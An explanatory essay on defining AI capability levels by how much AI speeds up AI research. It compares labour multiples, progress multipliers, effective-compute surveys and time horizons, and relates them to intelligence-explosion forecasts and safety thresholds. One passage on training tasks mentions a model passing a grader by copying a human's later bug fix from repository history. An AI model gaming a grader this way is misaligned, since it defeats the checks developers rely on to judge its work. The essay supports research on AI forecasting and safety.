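# Defining AI capability levels by how much they speed up research, and the narrow AI tools such definitions can miss

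## Why AI systems are rated by how much they speed up research

An AI capability level is a named stage of AI development to which people attach a forecast, a safety measure or a promise not to release a model. Some forecasters and AI companies now define these levels by how much a system speeds up AI research, often called "AI R&D". This includes all the work that makes AI systems more capable, from ideas and code to experiments, data and training tasks. They express the speed-up as a multiple, so a "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its staff work three times faster. Older levels, such as "transformative AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), are based on AI's effect on the economy or the range of things it can do.

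The older terms are easy to misunderstand. Suppose a trade minister and a grant-maker agree that some coming AI system will be transformative. The minister is thinking of the "fourth industrial revolution" of conference speeches. The grant-maker works for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that used the term in its AI funding, and is thinking of something on the scale of the first industrial revolution. On six measures of human well-being, that revolution changed more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. The minister and the grant-maker would therefore plan for very different futures, despite agreeing on the word. Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the foundation's definition misunderstood it in this way.

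### Economic effect and breadth of skill

The definition came from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which gives a short version and a longer one. The short version is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that left so much to judgment, Karnofsky added the longer version, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition. It could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or behind more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could be the main driver itself, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. Karnofsky called even this version "far from precise",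 but wanted it to include systems that were strong in a few important fields even if they lacked many human abilities.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Filan (2021) asked her whether a definition that specifies only the impact, and nothing about the program, was concrete enough to work with. She agreed that it wasn't very concrete, but defended it because it isolates what people care about. To make forecasts, she had to use a proxy, the computing power needed to train one model that would cause the transition if copied everywhere. Her estimate of that computing power spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

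Growth statistics are useful to forecasters, but much less useful for deciding when a company should secure its model files or call in outside evaluators. They come out after the event, and they depend on laws, prices and how quickly customers adopt a product as well as on what the system can do. A model could run for months inside a company's own data centre, doing work that nobody sells, and barely affect these statistics.

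Definitions of AGI describe the system instead. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition combines breadth with autonomy. Competent people disagree about whether the same model meets it. In January 2026 Cotra took up the question in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, after the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was basically AGI or at least met OpenAI's definition. She thought it did not, partly because it could not yet run a vending machine profitably. The argument resumed in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, announced, without defining the term, that AGI had arrived.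 According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such announcements confuse the debate unless someone first settles what the term means.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and adapts the tests psychologists use on people to measure it. The score has ten parts worth 10 per cent each, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, hearing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent, but both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

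This definition at least provides a measurement, but its equal weights mean that a system loses as many points for lacking hearing as for lacking reasoning. A model with no vision, no hearing and no points for speed could score at most 70 per cent, however well it programmed, and the scale doesn't measure skill beyond that of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. The definition also leaves unclear whether a system qualifies by performing well when someone prompts it, an ambiguity that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes as relevant to decisions. Someone planning safeguards would want to know, because a system that answers questions requires different precautions from one that carries out projects alone.

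### Why AI research became the yardstick

Karnofsky's longer definition already included an AI scientist, and he later argued in a series of posts that AI able to automate human research and development would be enough for explosive effects even if it did not qualify as AGI. The glossary of AISafety.info, a site that introduces newcomers to AI safety, lists this idea under the acronym PASTA. It also lists "seed AI", which, like PASTA, does not have to be good at much beyond its main task. A seed AI is good enough at programming AI to start a process of self-improvement that could end in superintelligence, an intellect far beyond humans in virtually every domain.

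A system that speeds up AI research can have wider effects than one that speeds up battery chemistry, because it leads to better AI, which may then be good at battery chemistry, breaking into computers, virology and AI research itself. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives essentially this reason in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* for rating systems by their effect on AI companies' labour. He argues that faster AI progress could quickly bring much greater capability of every kind. If he is right, planners who track how much AI speeds up AI research will get some warning about abilities that no current model has.

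Cotra makes a similar argument in another post in Planned Obsolescence. She expects AI research and AI production (the chips, factories and power plants behind the systems) to determine how fast every other sector advances, so she defines her milestones for those two areas. AI research reaches what she calls adequacy when AI systems could make any progress at all without humans. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing the humans would, and supremacy when removing the humans would speed it up. She guesses that adequacy is at most a couple of years away, that parity could take a couple of years more, and that supremacy would follow within another year. She also points out that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

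*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. Anthropic says its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research in August 2026 with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1 per cent in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). These figures don't measure how much the research sped up, because a company could hand over a quarter of its research to AI and gain a little speed or a lot.

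### How staff time and computing power become a better model

An AI company has two main inputs, staff time and computing power. A researcher thinks of a change, say a new way of filtering the text that a model learns from, and an engineer writes the code. They try the change on a small model, compare the result with the old method, and usually drop the change. The changes they keep go into a large training run, which produces the next model. The trials and the large run also need computing power, which is expensive. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, put OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026 at around $19 billion.

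An AI tool that writes code quickly saves staff time but doesn't shorten the queue for chips, and may well lengthen it. Greenblatt therefore rates systems by a labour multiple, which is how many times faster a company's staff would have to work without the AI to be as well off as they are with it. A labour multiple of five need not make research five times faster, because the experiments still have to run. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models the general problem and finds that the effect of AI on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If AI instantly does the work that used to take half of a project's hours, the project goes only twice as fast, and making the AI better at the same tasks won't speed it up further.

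The training itself has stages. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Companies then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model so that successful approaches become more likely. The task, the setting in which the model attempts it, and the grader together make up a training environment. (Usage varies in the industry, and some people keep "environment" for the setting alone.)

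For example, suppose a code repository, which stores program files and a record of every change to them, contains a simple calendar program. The program has a bug that gives February 28 days even in leap years, and one of its automatic tests fails. The task is to fix the bug. The setting is a computer with the repository on it, where the model can read files, edit them and run programs. The grader runs the tests and checks whether they pass.

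Suppose the model attempts a task 64 times. If five attempts pass, training makes it more likely to do what those five did and less likely to do what the others did. If all 64 fail or all 64 pass, it learns nothing, because no attempt was better than any other. So a useful task has to be hard but not impossible. It must also be hard to pass the grader without solving the task. When Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people across the industry, this quality criterion came up most consistently. In a badly prepared repository, for instance, the model can find and copy the later change in which a human programmer fixed the bug.

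Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly gave prices of $200 to $2,000 per task for this kind of work, with rare cases at $20,000. Mechanize, a start-up in the business, estimates that a company then spends about $2,400 of computing power on each task in training, so a cheap, sloppy task can waste more money than it saved. In September 2025 the news outlet The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Large companies spend far more than that on chips, but Barber and Denain still describe making environments and tasks as a key bottleneck. Cotra had told Filan in 2021 that a shortage of data and environments might delay transformative AI even after the computing power became affordable.

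### The intelligence explosion

The worry that one capability could bring many others dates back to at least 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

In the present-day version, the system at first only has to do the work of AI research, not beat people at everything. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton,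 Yoshua Bengio, the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. Its argument relies largely on the fact that a company can run many copies of a trained system at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand people who now develop the most advanced models.

A software intelligence explosion is the same loop with little or no added hardware. The gains come from software progress, which means getting more capability out of the same computing power. Chip factories take years to build, but a better algorithm or training method can be used almost as soon as it works. According to HotNews.ro, Chan and colleagues think preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible. The obstacles they name, according to InfoCom, are limits on hardware, the difficulty of automating the work completely, and diminishing returns to research.

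Diminishing returns alone can determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, and the improved AI completes the next in two thirds of the time. If that pattern holds, the doublings take 12 months, 8 months, a little over 5, and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. (A real series would hit some limit long before that.) But if good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, each doubling takes longer than the one before, even with AI doing all of the research.

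People can see the appeal of rating AI systems by how much they speed up research without resolving that dispute, but the appeal isn't obvious to everyone. A commenter on the AISafety.info glossary who tried to draft an entry for the labour multiple struggled to explain why readers should care about it. The case for the multiple depends on whether a single number can define a capability level when it has to stand for coding, experiments, ideas and data all at once, and on what that number misses. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that it could miss a model that is weak at the tasks people typically do, and so rates low, but is so good at mass-producing training environments that it sets off an intelligence explosion anyway.

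## Choosing what the multiple applies to

The "3x" in "3x AI" can apply to staff labour, software progress or total AI progress. If software progress is three times as fast, a company needs four months to find improvements that would otherwise take a year. Total AI progress also includes gains from using more computing power, which AI tools may not speed up at all.

Suppose a company's AI tools give it a labour multiple of 3. Its experiments must still wait for chips, and Greenblatt guesses that this removes about a quarter of the added speed, so software progress runs 2.5 times as fast. He also assumes that software accounts for 40% of AI progress and extra computing power for the other 60%. Only the software part speeds up, so total AI progress runs at 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6, or 1.6 times its old rate. People could fairly call the same tools a 3x AI, a 2.5x AI or a 1.6x AI, depending on which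 of these rates they measure.

Confusing these numbers can be a serious mistake. Greenblatt guesses that a labour multiple of 10 would speed up total AI progress only about 3.2 times. So if a company promises tighter security "at 3x" and means total progress, the promise takes effect at roughly the system he calls a 10x AI.

### Greenblatt's labour definition

The labour version comes from *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, which Greenblatt published in December 2024. A multiple of Y means the AI is as useful for making more powerful AIs as having the company's employees run Y times faster. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and it gets a reasonable time, perhaps six months, to fit the new system into its work. The comparison is with staff who have only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt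 excludes faster chip design and calls this a pragmatic simplification.

This definition is based on usefulness, which can rise more or less than speed does. Suppose a coding tool lets an engineer make twenty charts of a training run in the time she used to need for one. If she needed only one chart, the other nineteen may be worth almost nothing to the company, even though she is twenty times faster at making them. A tool that left everyone's pace unchanged but steered them away from doomed experiments could be worth as much as a much faster staff. In a survey on the use of AI tools, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked about the two separately, with one question about the increase in speed and three about the increase in value produced.

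Greenblatt doesn't fully separate them. In a footnote, he suggests thinking of the multiple roughly as the average speed-up on tasks that aren't held up by limited computing power or other outside delays. For the engineer with her twenty charts, that average could be far higher than the multiple under the main definition. The main definition is better for judging whether a company has reached 3x, because a company can raise its average speed-up by doing many easy, unimportant tasks.

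### What the levels would look like

Greenblatt names four levels and guesses what each would look like if AI methods don't change much. The table's last column gives his rough conversion of each level into the length of task, in human working time, at which such a system would match people.

| Level | Greenblatt's guess | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | About as smart as a junior engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's new junior hires, but far more knowledgeable, very fast and very persistent | 4 hours |
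| 10x AI | About as smart as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, with the same advantages, though still somewhat less reliable than a person | 2 days |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | About as smart as a top human expert, and ahead of the experts in virtually every field once its other advantages count | More than a year |
| Very generally superhuman AI | No guess, because everything becomes "really, really hard to predict" | None given |

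He put three question marks after both the 4 hours and the 2 days. A 3x AI would do some of its work alongside people, like a more independent version of the coding assistants of 2024. It would also do some longer jobs alone, asking for help when it got stuck, and it would do some really stupid things. Greenblatt thought it plausible that o3, which OpenAI had just announced, was already a 3x AI or close to one.

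The lower two levels in the table are defined by multiples, and the upper two by comparisons with people. Greenblatt switched because he finds it useful to mark separately the point at which human thinking is totally obsolete. He thinks it is very unclear what labour multiple an expert-dominating AI would have. It might be above 30, but that would depend heavily on the AI's running cost, its speed, and how far a company could split its research among many copies working at the same time. He also thinks the multiple becomes less helpful for discussing safety measures once human thinking is obsolete.

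Comparing AI with experts also raises problems. Greenblatt first required the AI to be at least twice as fast as the experts and half the price. He later dropped the half-price requirement because once AI could do the experts' work, their wages would fall and computing power would become more expensive until employers hardly cared which they used. He now requires only that the AI's cost be within a factor of five of the experts'. One reader objected that some engineers deep in the chip supply chain know their own operation in such detail that an AI might need a month of their help before it could replace them. Read literally, the definition would then mean that the level would not be reached until long after AI had overtaken people at everything important. Greenblatt agreed that he had left this unclear and said he now sets aside experience that is very specific to one job.

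He also came to regret leaving out AI that can fully automate AI research. He thinks this level probably falls below expert-dominating AI, which would have to make up for every weakness relative to people, such as poor vision, even if it didn't matter for AI research. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* includes a guess that a company that had fully automated AI research could run the equivalent of 20,000 copies at once, each working at 50 times human speed and about as good as the tenth-best human AI research scientist, which comes to a million research scientists. The omission is serious for anybody who uses the levels to plan, because the usual argument for an intelligence explosion starts from full automation, and the list goes straight from a system like a median engineer to one that beats the top experts at nearly everything.

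### Why he prefers labour

Greenblatt wanted levels for discussing misalignment, the risk that an AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. For that purpose he prefers to describe what a system can do separately from the circumstances that determine how much it helps the company. People who agree about a model's abilities may disagree about how badly a shortage of chips slows research, or about how much of AI progress comes from hardware. If the level refers to total AI progress, they have to settle those disputes before they can say which level the model has reached.

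By his own figures, the circumstances can matter a lot. Suppose the company with the 3x AI runs out of money for chips and adds no computing power for a year. Software progress at 2.5 times its old rate contributes 0.4 × 2.5, which is 1, and hardware contributes nothing, so total AI progress is as fast as it was before the company had the tools. (This may be an overestimate, since the bottleneck would probably get worse.) Somebody watching only total progress would see no change, even though the company still had a system that tripled the value of its staff.

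Outside factors still have some effect when the multiple applies to labour, and Greenblatt doesn't claim otherwise. If chips get cheaper, for instance, the same salary bill pays for more copies of the AI, so the multiple goes up even though the model is the same.

### The progress multiplier in AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which a fictional company automates its own research and has superintelligence by the end of 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement that covers this part of the scenario, applies the multiple to software progress instead of labour. It compares two versions of the leading AI company, one that uses AI to speed up its work on algorithms and one that cannot. Neither can add much computing power. The progress multiplier is the number of weeks the company without AI needs to make as much software progress as the company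 with AI makes in one week. "AI" here means anything released after 2024, so the baseline is about two years later than Greenblatt's.

Greenblatt defines each level by the multiple and guesses what the system would be like, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland define each level by a job and guess the multiple that would follow. To count as their "superhuman coder", for example, an AI must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company must be able to run 30 such agents for every human researcher on 5 per cent of its computing power. They estimate that coding would then go about 100 times faster but software progress only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. They estimate a multiple of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher, which also chooses the experiments, 250 for an AI vastly better than the best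 human researchers, and 2,000 for one vastly better than the best people at every cognitive task.

These numbers are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the superhuman AI researcher. In one, they multiplied together the estimated gains from each way such an AI might help and got 417, which they thought was too high. The other two relied on surveys of researchers and gave 26 and 24. Greenblatt hoped to avoid disagreement on that scale by leaving the compute bottleneck out of his definition.

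The multiplier also stops making sense at the top of the scale. It compares how long the same progress would take with and without AI, which assumes that people could eventually make that progress alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilisation could never have made, just as humans have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. The multiplier for those discoveries is infinite, and the two say they aren't sure how to handle this conceptually. A milder version of the problem arises much earlier, because a company with AI help will pursue different research from one without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland deal with that by treating progress as if it had a single dimension.

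### Tripling total progress: the METR pilot

In August 2025 METR published the results of a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, in which "3x" referred to total AI progress. The survey expressed total progress as growth in effective compute, the computing power an older method would need to match a newer model. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute grows fourfold. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Cotra used the same idea in 2020 when she converted expected improvements in algorithms into an equivalent increase in training compute.

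METR and the institute asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Growth that used to take a year would then take four months. Anthropic, which once based a safety threshold on the same years, put the average growth at around 35 times a year, according to *The current state of RSPs*. Because growth compounds, tripling that pace would mean growth of 35 × 35 × 35, or about 43,000 times, in a year.

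It is hard to decide when two models made by different methods perform equally well. Earlier work often compared how accurately models predicted text, but that measure misses much of what companies now add in later stages of training, such as the ability to reason at length before answering. METR and the institute resorted to an imaginary panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. So even this definition depends on a judgment about economic value, the kind of judgment that made "transformative AI" hard to define.

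The participants were eight experts and ten superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in a forecasting tournament or on a public forecasting site. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and METR says they don't represent AI experts in general. The median probability given for the tripling was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to speed up greatly, and that any rapid gains would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

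Although METR had worked hard on the wording, it found signs in the participants' written reasoning that some of them had understood the concepts differently. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split. This makes some of the other answers hard to interpret. For each of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts gave a median probability above 18 per cent and the superforecasters gave one below 0.5 per cent. Telling both groups to assume a tripling did not close the gap. Some of the gap is surely real disagreement, because the superforecasters pointed to physical obstacles and to people intervening, but some may come from the two groups imagining different kinds of AI.

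The medians are uncertain because there were so few participants. On several questions their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR calls the results only suggestive. The misunderstandings are probably the more useful finding for somebody drafting a threshold, because even practised forecasters with a carefully worded definition did not all interpret "3x" the same way.

### Time horizons and plain descriptions

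A capability level can also be defined by task length. When Greenblatt wrote his post, the common version of this idea was "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t to do them. For example, a one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short video, and a one-hour AGI would have to do problem sets. Greenblatt was not confident that task length would turn out to be the variable that matters, and he did not see how to measure it, even in principle.

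The complaint about measurement became less convincing three months later, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time people typically need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It is narrower than t-AGI, because it depends on a particular set of tasks instead of most cognitive work. But an evaluator can calculate it by running a model on tasks that people have already timed, which isn't possible for a labour multiple.

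His other complaint still applies, because a model's time horizon doesn't determine how much the model helps. Suppose a model has a time horizon of eight hours, meaning it completes half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and the person has to redo the other half from scratch. If checking whether an attempt worked takes two hours, each task takes the person six hours on average, and the work goes 1.3 times as fast. If checking takes five minutes, the work goes almost twice as fast.

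Forecasters seem to find task length informative about acceleration. In the pilot, METR and the institute asked participants to suppose that AI was outperforming human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a tripling then rose from 8 to 18 per cent, though the experts' barely moved, from 20 to 20.5. Neither group thought that AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks of about a day each, would be very informative, since many of them expected that by 2027 anyway. METR takes this as partial support for the view that longer horizons help to predict the automation of AI research. It also warns that the month-long projects may differ from RE-Bench in more than length, and one participant wrote that RE-Bench did not capture novelty or open-ended planning well.

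A purely qualitative level, such as "as smart as a junior engineer", is the easiest kind to picture but probably the hardest to apply. Greenblatt offers such descriptions but doesn't want them to define the levels, because he expects people to "disagree radically" about how smart a given system is, and says they already do. Specifying the number of copies, their speed and the computing power they may use can make a description much more precise, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do for their superhuman coder. Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as a coding task and who the company's best coder is.

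### What speaks for each choice

The glossary commenter who struggled to write an entry for the labour multiple called it "pretty niche" and wasn't convinced that it was useful. This is a fair objection for a general glossary. Most people want to know how fast AI is improving, and it seems odd to teach them a number that by design leaves out half of the answer. The person who had suggested the entry replied that the obvious replacement, AI that speeds up AI development by a factor of N, has a problem too. The speed of AI development depends on many separate things, they argued, and a single number for all of them hides how they fit together.

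The labour multiple is most useful when a company has to decide what precautions a particular model calls for. The company's staff can debate what the model does for them without first agreeing on how chips limit research. But outsiders can hardly check the answer, because most of the evidence is about how the company's own employees work.

Software progress is the natural thing to multiply when judging whether a software intelligence explosion has begun. A company could have a very high labour multiple but gain little from it if its experiments were all waiting in a queue, and only a measure that includes the wait would show this. AI 2027 uses the progress multiplier to work out the number of months between milestones.

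Time horizons are a poor definition of acceleration but a reasonable early warning, because an outside evaluator with access to a model can measure them and track them from one release to the next.

Total AI progress matters most to governments and others outside the companies, because it determines how long they have to prepare for the next model. People can also estimate it from the models a company releases, without its internal records. But it can speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. Points on an index aren't effective compute, so the comparison is loose.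 Still, a company that had set a warning threshold at 1.6 times the old rate of total progress, expecting that only a 3x AI could cause such a speedup, might well have crossed it in 2024 because of a new way of training models.

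## Fixing the baseline and the uses of AI that count

A multiple compares a company that has an AI with a hypothetical version of the same company without it. Whoever estimates the multiple has to decide which tools the hypothetical company's staff would have, how many staff there would be and how many chips they would get. Two people who decide differently can report different multiples for the same model at the same company. Greenblatt puts most of his decisions in brackets and footnotes. Kokotajlo and Lifland put theirs in an appendix and admit that they "seem inelegant". Anyone who uses a threshold from either definition needs to adopt its conditions too.

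### Which older AIs the comparison staff may use

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* limits the comparison staff to AI available by January 2023. That includes the first version of ChatGPT, which was then about two months old, but not GPT-4, which came out that March. Greenblatt explains the date when he discusses AI that beats the top experts at nearly everything. Once such AI exists, the experts might leave most of their work to it, so comparing the AI with them would mostly mean comparing it with itself.

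A fixed baseline date matters because gains compound across releases. Suppose each new model makes a company's staff 1.5 times as productive as the previous model did. If the company compares each model only with the previous one, every release scores 1.5x, and a promise to tighten security at 3x never takes effect. Against a fixed baseline set before the first release, the first four releases score 1.5x, 2.25x, 3.4x and 5.1x, so the company has to tighten security at the third.

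AI 2027 uses a later baseline, the end of 2024, so the same AI gets a lower number. If the systems of 2023 and 2024 had already made staff 1.2 times as productive, a model with a labour multiple of 3 against the later baseline would have a multiple of 3.6 against the earlier one.

Companies sometimes use a period of years as the baseline instead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses this figure to estimate how much more research they may be getting done. But programmers had very little AI help in 2021 and many had a coding assistant by 2024, so the average for those years doesn't describe work without AI or with any particular AI.

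Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* uses the company's own earlier pace as the baseline. If the computing power needed to train a model used to halve every 12 months, an AI that makes it halve every 4 months has tripled software progress. A big advantage of this measure is that a company can calculate it from its own records. But the pace can change for reasons other than AI. If the company has doubled its research staff, software progress may speed up anyway. If good ideas have become so scarce that progress would otherwise have fallen by half, an AI that doubles progress will seem to have had no effect. Forethought's early warning sign is a doubling of the old pace that is "plausibly due to AI", and judging that still requires imagining the company without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid the problem of scarce ideas by comparing two versions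 of the company at the same moment, since both face the same scarcity.

People who work without AI are also getting harder to find. In February, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to join its new productivity experiment because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low, presumably because the people who get the most from AI are the least willing to give it up. A pilot listed in METR's *Notas de investigación* used an older model as the baseline instead. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster with the help of either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models. This design can show how much more useful one model is than the other, but getting a speed-up multiple relative to January 2023 would require linking many such comparisons, and the errors would build up.

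### The AI budget and the six months

Greenblatt caps AI spending at the company's salary bill. Some limit is necessary because models often do better with more computing power per task. One reader of his post pointed out that a model might succeed at a task only with an "obscene" amount of computing power, and thought that any definition would have to specify resources somehow.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who cost $500,000 a year each and together work about two million hours a year. It may then spend $500 million a year on AI. If an AI agent costs $50 an hour to run, that budget pays for ten million hours, or five for every hour of staff time. If an equally capable agent costs $1,000 an hour, it pays for only 15 minutes per hour of staff time. The company would probably save the expensive agent for its hardest problems and get a much lower multiple from it. Without the spending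 limit, the two agents would get the same rating.

Another reader thought the exact limit might not matter much, because switching to a new model usually helps more than spending more on the old one. If that's right, a company with a tighter limit would reach the same multiple perhaps one model later.

Tying the limit to salaries creates a smaller problem. If the company doubles everyone's pay, its AI budget also doubles, and the multiple may go up even though the staff and the model are the same. AI could also change wages and the price of computing power by replacing workers. Greenblatt considered handling the same problem at his expert-dominating level by using the wages and prices that earlier trends would have led to if AI had not replaced workers. That would work for the salary budget too.

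He allows about six months for adoption because a new model is of little use until people have learned which tasks to give it. During that time the company may deploy the model widely, but it may not fine-tune it further or improve its "elicitation", the instructions and tools used to get the best performance from a model. Otherwise, the company would end up rating a stronger system than the one it started with.

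But a model may not stay in use for six months. According to Kwa, code output per Anthropic contributor was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. He links the jump to 5.8 with a new model, Mythos Preview. Code output isn't a labour multiple, but a company that waited six months to rate a model in such a period would often have replaced it by then. For a safety threshold, the company therefore has to forecast how useful the model would become if staff had six months to get used to it and nothing better came along.

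### A fixed workforce and supply of chips

A company could also raise its multiplier by dismissing people. Suppose its AI is so good that its 1,000 researchers now add little. With the AI, the company finds 100 software improvements a week. Without it, the researchers would find 4. They would need 25 weeks to match one week with the AI, so the progress multiplier is 25.

Now the company dismisses 900 of them. With the AI, it finds 99 improvements a week, but without it the remaining 100 people would find only 1. The multiplier jumps from 25 to 99, even though the AI is the same and progress has slowed slightly. If the company dismissed everybody, the multiplier would be infinite.

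Kokotajlo and Lifland raise this problem in a footnote. They add that more chips would also raise the multiplier, because AIs can make better use of a large supply than people can. To fix this, they give both sides of the comparison the staff and chips that OpenBrain, the leading company in their scenario, would have if its growth continued on trend and nobody automated research. In the example, both sides get the 900 researchers back and the multiplier returns to 25. Any researchers who join only in the hypothetical comparison get time to adapt to the company and its AIs.

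This solution makes the multiplier a better measure of the AI, but at the expense of describing the company that has it. A start-up with 20 employees would have to estimate how much its AI would speed up research at OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this trade-off, warn readers not to treat the number as a multiple of a company's real staff, and call this the "least bad solution" they have found. The multiplier is suitable for a forecast, but a regulator who asked a company for it would not learn much about how fast that company's research was progressing.

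Greenblatt has no such condition, and in principle his labour multiple has the same weakness. Making ten remaining employees twice as fast is worth much less than doing the same for a thousand, so the fewer employees there are, the higher the multiple needed to match the AI's contribution. This probably matters little at 3x, when a company would still lose a great deal by dismissing its engineers, but it would matter more as people became less necessary.

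Changes in staff can distort simpler statistics too. Anthropic's eightfold figure is an average per active contributor, meaning anybody who contributed code in the previous twelve months. If 80 engineers each merge ten changes a month and 20 other employees merge almost none, the average is about eight. If the 20 stop contributing, they drop out of the count after a year and the average rises to ten, although nobody has become more productive. Kwa thinks this effect is unlikely to explain much of Anthropic's increase. He also notes that the average could fall if, say, salespeople started to write a little code.

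### AI used inside training

So far the AI has been doing roughly what employees do. Companies also use AI to help train new models, which is much harder to fit into the comparison. When they train a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, they often use other AIs to write practice problems or grade answers that a simple test can't check.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked whether a company could build an equally capable model on the same budget if its employees' brains ran twice as fast but they couldn't use earlier AIs for those jobs. The commenter wasn't sure, but found it plausible that the training method wouldn't work at all. The company would then have to find another method, and if that one was much worse, faster employees might not make up the difference. By the definition as written, GPT-4.1, or whichever model was used to train the first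 reasoning models, might already have been better than a 2x AI, which is clearly not what Greenblatt had in mind.

The objection is easier to understand given how much grading is involved. If a company trains a model on 100,000 tasks with 64 attempts at each, it has 6.4 million attempts to grade. At five minutes per attempt, that would take about 267 people a full year, or 133 people working twice as fast. The objection is weaker for tasks such as fixing a bug, because the company can check the result by running a test instead of using an AI grader. Nobody in the exchange established how much of the early reasoning models' ability depended on AI graders, so the claim about GPT-4.1 remains a possibility, but a definition that might give such a result still needs repair.

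Greenblatt replied that he meant AI speeding up work that employees might do or would typically do. He pointed out that using AIs to generate data, taken literally, includes reinforcement learning, since the model being trained generates its own attempts. If the comparison company couldn't use AI for that, it couldn't do reinforcement learning at all, however fast its staff worked. He therefore counts such uses only where the AI does work that employees would otherwise, or typically, have done.

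He admitted that this makes the definition less precise. For the task of fixing a calendar program, an AI that writes the tests is doing an engineer's job, so its work counts. The 64 attempts by the model in training don't count. It's less clear how much of the grading should count. Without AI, employees might have graded a few hundred answers to check that training was going well, but they would never have graded 6.4 million. The AI could get credit for all of the grading, a few hundred answers' worth, or none. What employees "typically" do also changes over time. Writing instructions for an AI grader may be an ordinary part of an engineer's week now, but it wasn't in January 2023.

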